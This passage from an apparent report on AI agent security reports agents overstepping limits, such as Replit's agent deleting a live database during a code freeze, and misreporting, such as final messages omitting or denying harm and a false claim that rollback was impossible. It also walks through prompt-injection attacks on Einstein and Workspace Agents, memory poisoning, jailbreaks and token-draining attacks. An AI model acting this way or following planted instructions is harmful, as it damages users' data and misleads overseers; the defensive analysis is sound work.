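Norms can change. If most people let agents read their messages, senders will come to expect it, and Nissenbaum's theory may then seem to justify whatever companies have made normal. She answers that breaking established norms counts against a new practice, but the practice can still be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. A reminder to answer a sister's message arguably serves family life quite well, particularly if the message never leaves the phone. Keeping the message to train a commercial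 model is much harder to justify.

The theory is useful in practice because it helps engineers consider who receives information and on what terms, which an "allow" button does not record. It does not tell them exactly what to build, since people disagree about norms, and the same Slack channel may be suitable for one joke but not another.

### Who consents for the other person

Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises many large technology companies for the European Union, has objected to a use of this kind. In late October, Grok Bot began collecting what the regulator calls third-party data to train AI models. The Insider's *Ирландский регулятор заставил компанию Илона Маска перестать обучать ИИ* defines this as personal information about one person that two others share, such as holiday photographs sent to a friend who uses an agent. The term also covers personal information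 that the agent gathers from the internet.

Dale Sunderland, one of the three commissioners, told Politico that the regulator had asked Elon Musk's social network X to suspend this use of the data, and that X had confirmed doing so. The commission is also talking to another, unnamed company that plans to train models on data from agents.

X suspended the training at the regulator's request, so there is no ruling yet on whether it was lawful. The regulator did not object to agents reading the data. Sunderland said that the operation of agents was not itself the problem, according to UA.News' *Irish regulator halts X AI training on Grok Bot data*. *Irische Datenschützer stoppen Grok-Training* (Gerke, 2026) makes the same distinction. A user who gives an agent a message to help with a task has not given the company permission to train on the personal data in it.

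It is an open question whether one person may let an agent read what another has written. People have always accepted some risk in writing to a friend, who may lose the letter or show it to her husband. Many also keep their mail on a company's servers. Requiring every sender's consent would make an email agent almost useless, because an ordinary inbox contains messages from hundreds of people.

Agents can copy conversations far more systematically than an indiscreet friend, and the sender cannot see it happening. Engadget's *Signal now blocks screenshots by default to stymie AI agents* points out that blocking screenshots on your own phone does not protect your messages on someone else's. The risk grows quickly with the size of a group. If one person in ten has given an agent access to their messages, and people decide this independently, there is a 10% chance that an agent can read a message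 you send to one friend. In a group with 20 other members, the chance that at least one has given an agent access is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If only one person in 100 has done so, the chance is still about 18%.

Others can also obtain copies stored on a company's servers. According to Antena 3's *Marele pericol al agenților AI din telefoane*, Udbhav Tiwari of Signal warned that governments could get the data agents collect by demanding it, without having to break encryption. He was describing a possibility rather than a known case.

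A workable compromise would let an agent read a message for a task its user has requested, but forbid the provider from keeping the message afterwards or training on it. This would preserve most of the agent's usefulness and limit what happens to the sender's words, though the sender would still have to trust a provider they did not choose. Britain's data protection regulator is preparing guidance on how the law applies to agents. Meta, which has just launched Muse there, has agreed to voluntary monitoring and reporting, Antena 3 reports.

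## Actions, records and memories that nobody authorised

An agent that only reads a message leaves the message as it was. An agent with permission to write can also change things, and then its user may lose integrity as well as confidentiality. For an agent, integrity covers:

- what it does, such as sending a message or paying a bill
- what it changes in stored data, such as a contact list or a database
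- what it carries into later sessions, mainly through its memory

In the dental example, the agent could cancel the check-up, replace the dentist's email address in the user's contacts with a stranger's, or save a false note that she has moved to another clinic. She may not notice the wrong address until she writes to the dentist and gets no answer, and the note could misdirect her bookings for years.

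### Hijacked and mistaken agents

A hijacked agent follows an attacker's instructions. A mistaken agent works on its user's task but misreads what she wants or misses a hazard.

Most of the known harm from AI agents comes from mistakes, although researchers mostly demonstrate hijacking. *Replication of Agentic Security Events* (Wang, Alam and colleagues, 2026) collects public reports of agent incidents since January 2025. Prompt injection accounted for 76 of the 89 attacks researchers demonstrated on real products, but 62 of the 72 cases of harm outside tests had no attacker. The figure of 62 may be too high, because a hijacking that nobody recognised would look like a mistake.

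Victims often cannot tell whether an agent was hijacked or made a mistake, because in both cases it acts through the same account with the same permissions. A contact list's history, for example, would show the same change either way. The agent's own explanation is little help. Wang and colleagues rebuilt many of the incidents as offline tests, and in 77 of the 136 sessions in which Gemini 3.5 Flash caused harm, its final message omitted or denied the harm. The model may have failed to recognise the hazard rather than deliberately concealed the harm. The researchers examined 164 harmful sessions from two models and found none in which the agent had named the hazard before acting.

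A better test is to run the task again without the suspicious text. If the agent keeps changing the address when the stranger's email is present and never does when it is absent, the email is the likely cause. But the user does not have the full input the model received, so only the provider could run this test properly, and only if it kept the input.

The answer affects what she should do next. After a hijacking, she needs to find the planted text and check what else the attacker obtained. A mistake involves no planted text, so a filter that looks for injected instructions would not have prevented it.

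### Changing customer records through a public form

Salesforce Einstein is an assistant for employees who work with Salesforce's customer database. In August 2025 the security company Zenity showed that an outsider could make it alter customer records, according to SecurityWeek's *Major Enterprise AI Assistants Can Be Abused for Data Theft, Manipulation*.

Salesforce had given Einstein an unusual defence. When Einstein looked up records, ordinary software displayed them on the screen and the model did not read them. Zenity Labs' *Prompt Mines* explains that the records nevertheless stayed in the conversation, so the model did read them if the employee asked a follow-up question. The attack used this gap:

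1. The attacker sent four support requests through a form on the company's public website. Subject lines could hold only 255 characters, so the attacker split the instructions between them.
2. An employee asked Einstein for the open cases. The screen displayed only the first three, so the planted ones could stay out of sight.
3. The employee asked what the first case was about. The model took the planted text for company policy and replaced the email address of every contact.

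The employee only had to ask two routine questions. The employer must also have given Einstein an action for updating contact details, which it did not have by default.

The replacement addresses were on a domain the attacker controlled. The Decoder's *Agent-based AI systems face growing threats from zero-click and one-click exploits* reports that these addresses encoded the original ones, so the attacker could see whom each message was meant for. Changing the stored data would therefore have caused a continuing leak of the company's mail.

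This was a demonstration, and Zenity reported no real victims. Salesforce told SecurityWeek that it had fixed the flaw on 11 July 2025 and tested the repair. Zenity wrote in an undated account that the attack still worked and that Salesforce had offered no timetable, but it may have written this before the repair. Salesforce's statement is more specific, but the company also has the strongest interest in saying that the flaw is fixed.

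### Building a malicious agent with one link

The second demonstration created a new agent instead of hijacking an existing one. Workspace Agents, a ChatGPT feature for businesses, can use an employee's connectors and run on a schedule. The employee describes the agent she wants, and a builder sets it up.

In June 2026 Zenity Labs reported that the builder would run instructions in a link as soon as the page opened. The Reprompt attack had exploited the same weakness in Copilot. The victim had to click the link while logged in to ChatGPT, have access to Workspace Agents, and have already authorised at least one connector.

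After the victim clicked the link, the builder created an agent, attached her connectors and scheduled it to run every five minutes. On each run, the agent checked her inbox for instructions from the attacker, carried them out and emailed back the results. The Decoder's *One tampered ChatGPT link could spawn a rogue AI agent* describes tests in which the agent found a database password in Slack and wrote to colleagues in the victim's name, asking them to log in on a page that the attacker controlled.

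Workspace Agents normally need approval before they send mail. The builder could change that setting, and the link contained an instruction to do so, so the attacker did not have to trick anyone into approving anything. A safer design would let only a person loosen the approval settings, with a separate click.

OpenAI fixed the flaw on 8 June, four days after the report, by removing the part of the web address that carried the instructions. This blocks new attacks by this route, but it would not by itself remove an agent that someone had already built, because the agent's schedule no longer depends on the link. Zenity describes only its own tests.

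### How one false memory affects later tasks

A false memory also persists, without any new agent to discover. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, divide such an attack into stages:

1. **Writing.** The user asks her agent to summarise a stranger's document. Hidden text in it makes the agent save a false note about her, such as that she always wants exported files uploaded to a certain address.
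2. **Retrieval.** Weeks later, she asks the agent to export her tax records. The harness searches its memory for relevant notes and adds the false one to the model's input. The document is no longer there to arouse suspicion.
3. **Use.** The model treats the note as her preference and uploads the records to the attacker's address.

The attack fails if any stage fails, so its success rate is a product:

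P(success) = P(written) × P(retrieved, if written) × P(used, if retrieved)

An attacker can raise the second factor by wording the note like the questions the user will probably ask. Pulipaka and colleagues used language models to do this and to find hidden instructions that would work in many different documents.

With these optimised attacks, GPT-5.5 saved the false note in up to 99.8% of tests. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was much more resistant, saving only 15 notes in a set of 200 aimed at the agent's actions. Once the harness had retrieved a false note, the agent took the action the attacker wanted in 60–89% of tests, depending on the model. Against assistants that use a separate program to manage memory, the whole attack succeeded in 41–74% of conversation tests and in up to 66% of tests on agent tasks close to the note's subject.

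Even a false note that the agent seldom retrieves can do more damage than an ordinary injection, which usually affects one task. Suppose a user gives her agent ten tasks a day, the harness retrieves the note in one task out of ten, and the model acts on it 60% of the time. That one note then misdirects about 18 tasks a month until somebody deletes it. The earlier estimate of compromised tasks counted each successful attack once, so it would be too low for attacks on memory.

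The design of an agent's memory affects how easily it can be poisoned. *MemPoison* (2026) tested ten agents without defences and found corruption rates of 55–67%. Memories that kept the planted text intact were the most vulnerable, while breaking text into separate facts diluted it. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) compared two agents and found Hermes easier to poison than OpenClaw. This is partly because Hermes copies its saved memory into the system prompt at the start of every session, so a false note reaches the model whether or not it is relevant. However, saving and recalling freely also makes an agent convenient over long projects.

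High success rates in laboratory tests may overstate how often attackers could plant false memories in practice. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) notes that an earlier attack, which planted its memories more than 95% of the time, was tested largely under idealised conditions. The ZombieAgent attack showed that false memories could persist in ChatGPT itself, but also only in researchers' tests.

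There is also evidence that companies have tried to plant favourable memories in real users' assistants. Microsoft (2026) found 50 different prompts meant to do this, from 31 companies, in 60 days of email traffic. Most were behind buttons labelled "Summarize with AI", which open the user's assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source.

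These were legitimate businesses looking for publicity, and ready-made software lets any website add such a button. The user asked for a summary and never authorised a memory, so saving one would be a loss of integrity even if the company's products were good. Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many assistants saved anything, and it could no longer reproduce several of the behaviours people had reported earlier. Users can check their assistant's memory settings for such entries and delete them.

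### Deletions without an attacker

The best-known mistake by an agent dates from July 2025, when a coding agent made by Replit deleted the live database of SaaStr, a community for software businesses. This happened during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything, and the user had repeatedly told the agent not to make changes without permission. Replit's chief executive confirmed the deletion.

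Reports blamed the SaaStr incident on the agent's development work using the same database as the live site. Wang and colleagues tested this explanation by asking agents to fix a bug in a project whose tests erased and recreated a table in the live database. Current models wiped the live records in about half of the sessions. No live records were lost in 15 sessions where the tests used a temporary database. These results support the explanation, although a reconstruction cannot show exactly what happened at SaaStr. They also suggest that denying the agent access to the live database is much safer than telling the agent to leave it alone.

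In 2026, a user reported that Claude Cowork had destroyed documents while reorganising files in Apple's iCloud. To save space, iCloud can store a file's contents online and leave an empty placeholder on the computer. Cowork copied the placeholders to a new folder and then deleted the originals. The case is unusually well documented because Wang and colleagues could reproduce it in finished products.

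Wang and colleagues gave the same job to two coding agents, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, running without approval prompts. Both lost the placeholder files in all three of their sessions, but neither lost any ordinary files. A newer model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, did not make this mistake. The user wanted her files moved and the old copies deleted, so the agent had permission for each step. But she never authorised it to destroy the only copy, so the failure counts as a loss of integrity as well as a badly done job.

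A Meta safety employee told her AI agent, OpenClaw, only to suggest which emails to delete. When the conversation grew too long, OpenClaw compressed it and lost that instruction, then deleted more than 200 of her emails. An instruction that exists only in the conversation is therefore a weak safeguard for a long task.

### Why false reports make recovery harder

An action is reversible if somebody can restore the earlier state in time and without unreasonable expense or effort. This depends mostly on the system the agent acts on. Many mail services keep deleted messages for a while, so users can restore them, but a sender can't undo an email that the recipient has read. Muse's unauthorised Airbnb booking was costly to undo because it was non-refundable. In the Einstein demonstration, the company could have decoded the original addresses and put them back, but it could not have made the messages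 that had already gone to the attacker private again.

People also have to know that something needs restoring. Suppose a company backs up its database every night and keeps each copy for a week. If an agent deletes some records but reports success, and an employee notices ten days later, none of the remaining backups will contain those records. Had the agent reported the deletion honestly on the first day, the company could easily have restored them from the previous night's backup.

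A false report of failure can also do harm. Jason Lemkin, SaaStr's founder, wrote that Replit's agent had told him a rollback could not restore his database. He tried one anyway, and it worked. If he had believed the agent, he might have started rebuilding the data by hand or accepted the loss. When users suspect an agent has made a mistake, they should check the files or database directly before relying on what the agent says about them.

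### What confirmation prompts stop

Many agents ask for approval before they send, delete or buy something. In principle this protects against both hijacked and mistaken agents, because the user can refuse an action whatever caused it.

Wang and colleagues tested confirmation with a simulated user who approved only what the task required. None of the five models caused harm across all 135 sessions, but they completed a smaller share of tasks. GPT-5.6-luna, for example, completed 7 of 27 tasks (26%) with confirmation and 94 of 234 (40%) without any defence.

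Real users are far less strict. In the study *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), people who reviewed an agent's actions approved 96 of the 238 overreaching ones they saw (40%). Another group wrote rules in advance for which actions needed a prompt, and approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were still asked about. The groups did not see the same mix of actions, so the higher rate does not prove that writing rules made people careless. But in an initial sample of 94 people, the rules blocked 25 percentage points less overreach overall than ordinary review.

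Repetition weakens prompts further. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) describes approval fatigue, in which people who keep approving requests stop paying close attention. If an agent asks for approval 200 times a day and one request in 1,000 is harmful, its user sees a harmful one about every five days. Clicking "allow" without reading gives the right result 99.9% of the time, so she learns from experience that reading is a waste of effort.

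Some people turn off the prompts that ask them to approve an agent's actions. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that automatic approval had contributed to 80 of them. In 31, the prompt had not given the user enough information. Such prompts typically show a command but not its effect, and a short, familiar command may run a script that does almost anything.

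*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) points out that even a clear description of an action may not be enough to judge it, because the necessary information may lie elsewhere. Sending a spreadsheet to a colleague looks harmless unless the user knows that the agent added everyone's salary to it three steps earlier.

According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), agents are designed to look for another way when a user denies a request, so refusing does not always stop them. The study suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone and warn more strongly when it cannot. Providers could then ask less often about harmless steps and save the user's attention for the few that matter.

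Stating the consequence in a warning also seems to help, at least with models. When Wang and colleagues added a warning that stated both the hazard and its consequence, Claude Sonnet 4.6 caused harm in 1 of 40 sessions, compared with 58% when the warning stated only the hazard. People may respond differently, but "this will erase 1,206 customer records" is surely easier to judge than the command that would erase them.

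Attackers can exploit tired reviewers too. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind expects attacks designed to wear users down with approval requests or to show them harmless-looking summaries. It also notes that Anthropic and the search company Perplexity identify approval fatigue as a core weakness. Approval prompts are worth having for rare and irreversible actions, but a provider should not count on them to stop most bad actions.

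### When an invented statement is an integrity failure

Models also make false statements without changing anything. Wang and colleagues call it fabrication when an agent asserts false facts and somebody relies on them. In one case from their sources, the AI support agent for the coding tool Cursor reportedly invented a login policy in 2025, causing customers to cancel their subscriptions.

It is better to judge integrity by whether anything changed without authority than by whether the user relied on an invented statement. Reliance makes the statement more harmful, but using it as the test would make the same answer a security failure for a customer who believed it and only an error for one who didn't. An invented answer that stays in the conversation is just a wrong answer. It becomes an integrity failure if the agent writes it into a record or a memory, or acts on it in a way the user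 did not authorise. For example, if Muse invented the bank balances it sent to a Meta employee, the message was a wrong answer, but if Muse also saved them as facts about him, it corrupted his stored data. A statement planted by an attacker is an integrity failure even if it stays in the conversation, because someone without authority has changed what the agent tells its user.

An agent's wrong answer can cause a security failure, such as a loss of confidentiality, when a person acts on it. In March 2026 an engineer at Meta asked an internal agent for technical help, and following its advice exposed sensitive company and user data to employees who were not authorised to see it. *AI Agents in Production* (Bonner, 2026) reports that the exposure lasted about two hours. Meta said that no user data was mishandled and that a human engineer could have given equally bad advice.

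An agent's false report about its own work is the hardest case to classify. If the agent deletes files but says in the chat that it moved them, the deletion is the integrity failure, and the report is a wrong answer that helps to hide it. But if a company keeps the agent's reports as its official log, a false report corrupts the record that investigators will use to find out what happened.

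## Outages, overload and denial of service

Engineers usually measure availability as the share of time a service works. A service with 99.9% availability is down for about nine hours a year. This is a fair measure of what a chatbot's users lose, because someone who gets no answer can ask again later, but it is less suited to agents, whose tasks may run for hours and need several services throughout.

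Suppose a service fails about nine times a year, for an hour each time. A question that takes a minute to answer has about a 0.1% chance of running into one of these failures. A ten-hour task has about a 1% chance, or about 10% if it needs ten such services.

A failure can also leave a task half done. If an agent buys a flight but stops before it books the hotel, its user may be stuck with a ticket she can't use. If the agent loses its connection after ordering the ticket but before the airline confirms it, it may try again and buy a second one. Programmers can prevent this by giving each order an identifier, but only if the airline's system checks for repeats.

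Outages have four main causes:

- a fault or a bad update
- more demand than the provider can handle
- a deliberate attack
- a shutdown for safety, in which the provider stops the service to prevent something worse

### Faults and bad updates

OpenAI had outages on four days in one week of July 2026 and later explained them on its status page. The first affected image generation in ChatGPT. OpenAI (2026) writes that a software update increased memory use, which reduced the number of requests its systems could handle. The requests moved to the remaining systems, which began to fail under the extra load. Engineers call this a cascading failure. If ten machines run at 80% of capacity and three fail, the other seven would need to run at 114%.

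Engineers went back to the old software, added temporary capacity and limited requests. Six days later, capacity that OpenAI had since brought online hit the same memory problem, and image generation failed again.

The outage on 23 July began at one of OpenAI's suppliers. According to OpenAI (2026), the supplier's maintenance system mistakenly extended routine work to additional network devices and removed routes that carried traffic into and out of a region. The supplier undid the change, but then its automatic protection against denial-of-service attacks switched on in other regions and dropped traffic. OpenAI does not explain what triggered the protection, but it may have been a rush of repeated requests as the network recovered, which can look like an attack. Service returned fully only after OpenAI's engineers persuaded the supplier to lift the protection from critical systems.

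BTW Media reports that OpenAI opened its public record of this incident at 15:36 UTC, 52 minutes after the errors began. Until then, users whose agents had stalled had no official notice to help them decide whether to wait or finish the job themselves.

Two days later, a configuration update stopped an internal service from retrieving user data, which broke logins and much else. Engineers reversed the update, but OpenAI (2026) says a bug in the deployment system let it be deployed again automatically an hour and a half later.

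Anthropic's explanations on its status page are shorter, and some notices, such as *Elevated errors across Fable 5* (2026), give no cause. In *Increased rate of errors for Opus 4.5* (2026), the company blames a configuration mismatch that sent too much traffic to some servers. *Elevated error rates on Opus 4.6* (2026) describes a slow network between parts of the system that runs the models. A copy of that notice gives the duration as nearly ten hours.

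| Date in 2026 | What failed | Cause | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12–13 January | Claude Opus 4.5 | Configuration mismatch | About 2 hours over two incidents |
| 26–27 March | Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 | Slow internal network | 9 h 46 min |
| 21 July | Images in ChatGPT | Update that used too much memory | 2 h 55 min, then some errors for 12 hours |
| 23 July | ChatGPT, Codex and OpenAI's service for developers | Supplier's maintenance, then its attack protection | 6 h 42 min |
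| 25 July | The same three products | Incompatible configuration, applied twice | 51 min and 34 min |
| 27 July | Images in ChatGPT | The same memory problem | 7 h 2 min |

Anthropic published a more detailed post-mortem on 23 April, after users had complained for a month that Claude Code was getting worse even though the service was running. *Anthropic's April 23 Postmortem* (ice-ice-bear, 2026) summarises the three causes as changed default settings, a caching bug and a single line in the system prompt that lowered evaluation results by 3%.

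An ordinary availability figure would not reflect this decline, because the service kept answering. It seems reasonable to call such a decline a loss of availability only when the agent can no longer do the job. A coding agent that needs two attempts instead of one has become worse but is still available.

### Too many users or an attack

In March 2026 a surge of new users contributed to a Claude outage that lasted several hours. *Claude crashes under 'unprecedented demand'* (Tom's Guide) links the surge to a campaign urging people to cancel their ChatGPT subscriptions. Providers cannot always fix a shortage of computing capacity quickly, because new capacity takes months to arrive. Anthropic told Fortune (2026) that the whole industry is short of computing power.

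An attacker can create the same shortage on purpose. The U.S. Department of Justice defines a distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attack as one in which many devices flood a service with data or requests so that legitimate users cannot reach it. An apparent DDoS attack took ChatGPT down for about 90 minutes on 8 November 2023. *Cyberattack Strikes OpenAI* reports that Sam Altman first attributed that week's trouble to interest in newly announced features. OpenAI later found "an abnormal traffic pattern reflective of a DDoS attack", according to SecurityWeek's *Major ChatGPT Outage Caused by DDoS Attack*.

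A group called Anonymous Sudan claimed responsibility. US prosecutors later charged two Sudanese brothers with running it and named ChatGPT among its targets. CBS News' *2 Sudanese brothers charged with running cyberattack-for-hire gang* reports that the group charged customers $600 or less for a major attack.

Altman's mistake is understandable, because a flood of requests looks much the same whether it comes from enthusiasts or attackers. A provider wants to serve the enthusiasts but block the attackers, and the July outage shows that automatic blocking can also shut out legitimate traffic.

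### Shutdowns for safety

Providers sometimes shut down a working service because it is dangerous. In March 2023, OpenAI took ChatGPT offline after a cache fault showed some users other people's data. This was surely right, since a few hours without a chatbot do much less harm than a continuing leak.

Stopping agents is hard because some will be in the middle of a task. Letting each one finish avoids half-done work but gives a hijacked agent time to complete a theft. A provider could instead cut off an agent's tools for sending, paying and deleting while still letting it read and explain how far it got, so that the user could finish the task by hand. A monitor that stops a legitimate task by mistake has the same effect on the user as an outage.

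### When a task needs ten services

A task might depend on a login system, a model, a container, a browser, a mailbox, a calendar and several other services. If the task needs all of them and they fail independently, the availability of the whole is the product of the separate availabilities. For ten services that each work 99.9% of the time:

0.999¹⁰ ≈ 0.990

The combination works about 99.0% of the time and fails for about 87 hours a year, compared with about 9 for a single service.

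The 99.9% uptime figure may be too high. OpenAI's outages on 23 and 25 July lasted just over eight hours in total, nearly all the downtime that 99.9% uptime allows in a year. But only some users saw errors, and OpenAI did not publish what share of requests failed.

Independence is also doubtful, because different products often rely on the same systems. BTW Media counted 18 affected components in the record of 23 July, across ChatGPT, Codex and the service for developers. *Claude problems on 23 November 2026* (2026), from the outage tracker IsAIDownNow, lists 1 hour 18 minutes of errors across Claude's website, Claude Code, Cowork and the developer service. The same site's *ChatGPT problems on 25 November 2026* (2026) lists 4 hours 24 minutes of errors across ChatGPT, ChatGPT Work and the web version of Codex.

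Shared faults reduce the total downtime for a task that needs every service. The task would lose 9 hours a year if all ten services always failed together and 88 if their outages never overlapped, so the estimate of 87, which assumes independent failures, is close to the worst case.

Shared faults make backups less effective. Suppose an agent can use either of two models, each available 99.9% of the time. If they fail independently, both will be down for about 32 seconds a year. If they always fail together, the backup doesn't help, and both will be down for about 9 hours a year.

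The 32 seconds look optimistic after 3 September 2026, when ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed, with user complaints rising within about half an hour of each other. International Business Times' *ChatGPT's Outage Drew Over 340,000 Reports* says that Cursor, a coding tool that uses models from several companies, blamed its own problems on the simultaneous failures of Grok and Claude.

OpenAI described its fault as a routing error, and SpaceX attributed Grok's failure to an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* notes that the companies identified no common cause. The overlap could therefore have been a coincidence or the result of a hidden shared dependency.

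The timing counts somewhat against a single cause. Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for multiple models* (2026) records a Claude incident that began at 13:26 and lasted 2 hours 57 minutes. The same tracker's *Elevated errors across ChatGPT and Codex* (2026) records an OpenAI incident that began an hour and a half later and lasted 1 hour 57 minutes. Rival services can also affect each other without sharing equipment, because when one fails, its users may move to another and cause a surge there.

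A fault at one supplier can stop agents at other companies. According to Pulsetic's *Elevated errors for Claude Opus 5* (2026), a problem at Anthropic on 24 August led Cursor to warn its users of "failed Agent turns", and the incident lasted more than three hours.

### Making an agent waste resources

A DDoS attacker has to send many requests, but one malicious document or tool may be enough against an agent, because the agent decides how long to keep working. The attacker can hide difficult puzzles in a document so that the model reasons at length, or have a tool return error messages that make the agent keep retrying. Providers charge developers by the token, a piece of text about the size of a short word, so the victim pays for the extra work.

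*Beyond Max Tokens* (Zhou, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested such an attack on six models in a simulator. The attack used malicious versions of ordinary tools. Each tool made the agent go through several unnecessary steps that required very long outputs before returning the correct result. In the most extreme case, the average output grew from 87 tokens to 57,255, or 658 times as many. Energy use rose by a factor of 100 to 560.

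The attack also harmed other users. Models keep their working data for each conversation in the memory of the graphics chips they run on. The attack raised the share of this memory in use from below 1% to a peak of 35–74% and slowed other work on the same machines by about half.

Such an attack is hard to notice because most of the agents still completed their tasks correctly. Safety models that read the whole exchange flagged fewer than 3% of the attacks, because they look for dangerous content and a long list of numbers is not dangerous. Limits on tokens and tool calls restricted the resources an attack could use, but the attack often used all that the limits allowed.

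The factor of 658 is a poor guide to what a real victim would pay, because the simulated tasks used so few tokens without the attack. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried a similar attack on a real agent, OpenClaw, and calculated the cost from published prices. They delivered the attack through a malicious skill, an add-on that the user installs.

| Model | Ordinary request | Most expensive attack | Increase | Correct result under that attack |
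|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | $0.019 | $0.286 | 14.8 times | Yes |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | $0.008 | $0.023 | 2.9 times | Yes |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | $0.187 | $1.011 | 5.4 times | No |

The increases were smaller partly because OpenClaw sends the model a long set of instructions even for an ordinary request, and partly because the models wrote short programs to produce the long outputs. Most of the extra cost came from rereading the growing conversation at every step.

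At an extra 27 cents per run, an agent that ran the Gemini version every five minutes would waste about $77 a day, possibly without showing its user anything. A subscriber who pays a fixed fee would lose her usage allowance instead, and her agent might stop before it reached the work she cared about. Dong and colleagues mention scheduled runs as a risk but switched them off in their tests. Both studies describe only the researchers' own tests.

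If an agent stops when it reaches its spending limit, an attacker can make a task fail by using up the limit, and any partial work may be lost. If the agent may start again with a fresh allowance, the attacker can drain that too. *Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a compromise in which software outside the agent's control divides the task into parts and gives each a token budget that retrying cannot renew. Interrupted parts can draw on one shared reserve, which is also finite, and completed parts stay completed.

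The proposal requires the operator to know the parts in advance and be able to check each one independently, for instance by looking up an order in the shop's database. This suits customer service better than a personal agent, whose user may ask for anything.

### The load on other people's websites

Agents can also overload websites that have no connection to their provider. A person looking for a hotel might open five pages, while an agent could open fifty and check the prices again every hour. If 100,000 people ask their agents to watch for concert tickets, and each agent reloads the page every ten seconds, the seller receives 10,000 requests a second. The servers may fail, though this is not a denial-of-service attack by the Department of Justice's definition, because nobody intends to disable the site.

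When an overloaded site returns an error, an agent may reload the page or try another route to the same information, which adds to the load. The usual remedy is for software to wait longer after each failed attempt. Because a provider runs all of its agents, it could also limit their combined requests to any one site, or fetch a public page once and share the copy among them. It should not share pages whose content depends on who is logged in, since that would risk the same kind of leak as ChatGPT's cache fault.

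More crudely, the website's owner can block agents, as Amazon does with Muse, but this also turns away customers who sent an agent to buy something. An automatic filter may not be able to tell their agents from programs that copy the whole site. Some owners retaliate. Google scanned the web and found a site that lured AI agents to a page of endless text, which is itself a resource-exhaustion attack, although its purpose was to keep them away. Such a page also wastes the allowance of any user whose agent gets caught there while doing a legitimate task.

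## Users who attack the service or use it against others

A hostile user has his own account and gives the agent instructions directly, whereas in an indirect prompt injection a stranger attacks the user. Training a model to distinguish its user's instructions from strangers' text therefore does not stop a hostile user.

It helps to classify hostile users by their victims:

- the provider, when they extract what it keeps secret or use its computers fraudulently
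- other users, when they take over accounts or plant something that others will open
- outsiders, who may have no account at all, when they use the agent for break-ins or fraud

Who is likely to notice an attack depends on the victim. A provider can see unusual use of its own models, and a customer may notice a strange bill, but an outsider under attack usually can't tell that an agent is involved or whose agent it is.

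One operation can have all three kinds of victim. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes criminals linked to ShinyHunters, a group known for data theft and extortion. They stole an API key (a password that lets a program use a model, with the use billed to the key's owner) and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations.

### Why a provider cannot trust its users

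Almost anyone can open an account. If one in 100,000 of ChatGPT's 1.2 billion weekly users meant harm, that would be 12,000 people, and OpenAI would know little about them beyond what they typed.

A defender and a criminal may both ask an agent to search a server for weaknesses and check whether one of them lets an intruder in. The difference is whether the server's owner agreed, and the conversation may contain no evidence of that. Some people are both defenders and criminals. One of the ShinyHunters extortionists claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to two companies he had also extorted.

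Engadget's *OpenAI has disrupted (more) Chinese accounts using ChatGPT* reports OpenAI's estimate that people use ChatGPT to detect scams three times as often as to create them. A model that refused to discuss scam messages would turn away more potential victims than scammers.

Jailbreaks exploit this ambiguity. Several jailbreaks used in real attacks needed only a false context, not ingenious wording. One group of spies told Claude that they worked for security firms and were running defensive tests. The owners of a network of fake dating apps gave Claude a system prompt that looked like ordinary role-play, and no single conversation revealed that they had promised their customers real people. In a few conversations, Claude identified the harm in its reasoning but stayed in character in its reply.

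Another method is to split a job into parts that look harmless. A buyer for a Moscow design bureau used Claude to get around European trade controls, and each request was for something routine, such as a price quotation or a list of suppliers.

Agents may also refuse less reliably when operating a computer. According to Axios' *Claude could be misused for "heinous crimes," Anthropic warns* (2026), Anthropic found two Claude models more susceptible to harmful misuse in some computer-use tests, although it considered the overall risk low.

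### Attacks on the provider

The system prompt is the easiest secret to steal, since a persistent user can sometimes get the model to repeat it. Leaking it usually does little harm unless a developer has put a password in it.

Anthropic describes a more damaging theft of this type. A Russian-speaking criminal injected instructions into the automated test environment of a company that builds on AI models and obtained its keys to several providers' models. He then tried similar attacks on about thirty AI companies in four days but failed to reach his target, an unreleased Claude model.

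Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and providers hide it or show only a summary. One reason is distillation, in which a developer trains one model to imitate another's output. The reasoning is better training material for a competitor than the answer alone because it shows each step towards the result.

Providers send the full reasoning to developers' software in encrypted form, and the software returns it with the next request, so the provider doesn't have to store it. In May 2026 the cryptographer Matthew Green showed in *Fooling around with encrypted reasoning blobs* that these encrypted blocks still worked outside their original conversation. He called the work a hobby project and did not consider the vulnerability very exciting.

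Panfilov, Schmotz and colleagues (2026), in *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs*, found that the reasoning blocks also worked in other people's accounts and often with other models from the same provider. A model with weaker protection could therefore reveal what a better protected one had written. The researchers recovered reasoning from models made by Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. They never saw the originals, but the recovered text was about as long as the providers' counts of the original reasoning, which is good evidence that most of it was genuine.

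Green says the providers did not acknowledge any security implications when he reported the original weakness. After the second report, they all acknowledged receipt, and Panfilov and colleagues could no longer carry out the attacks.

The first response was a mistake if Anthropic's later account is right. In September, Anthropic accused two Chinese AI companies, Moonshot and DeepSeek, of using the same kind of replay to collect Claude's reasoning. It had measured DeepSeek's campaign in July, two months after Green's report. The August paper shows that such a theft was feasible, but the evidence about who committed it comes from Anthropic.

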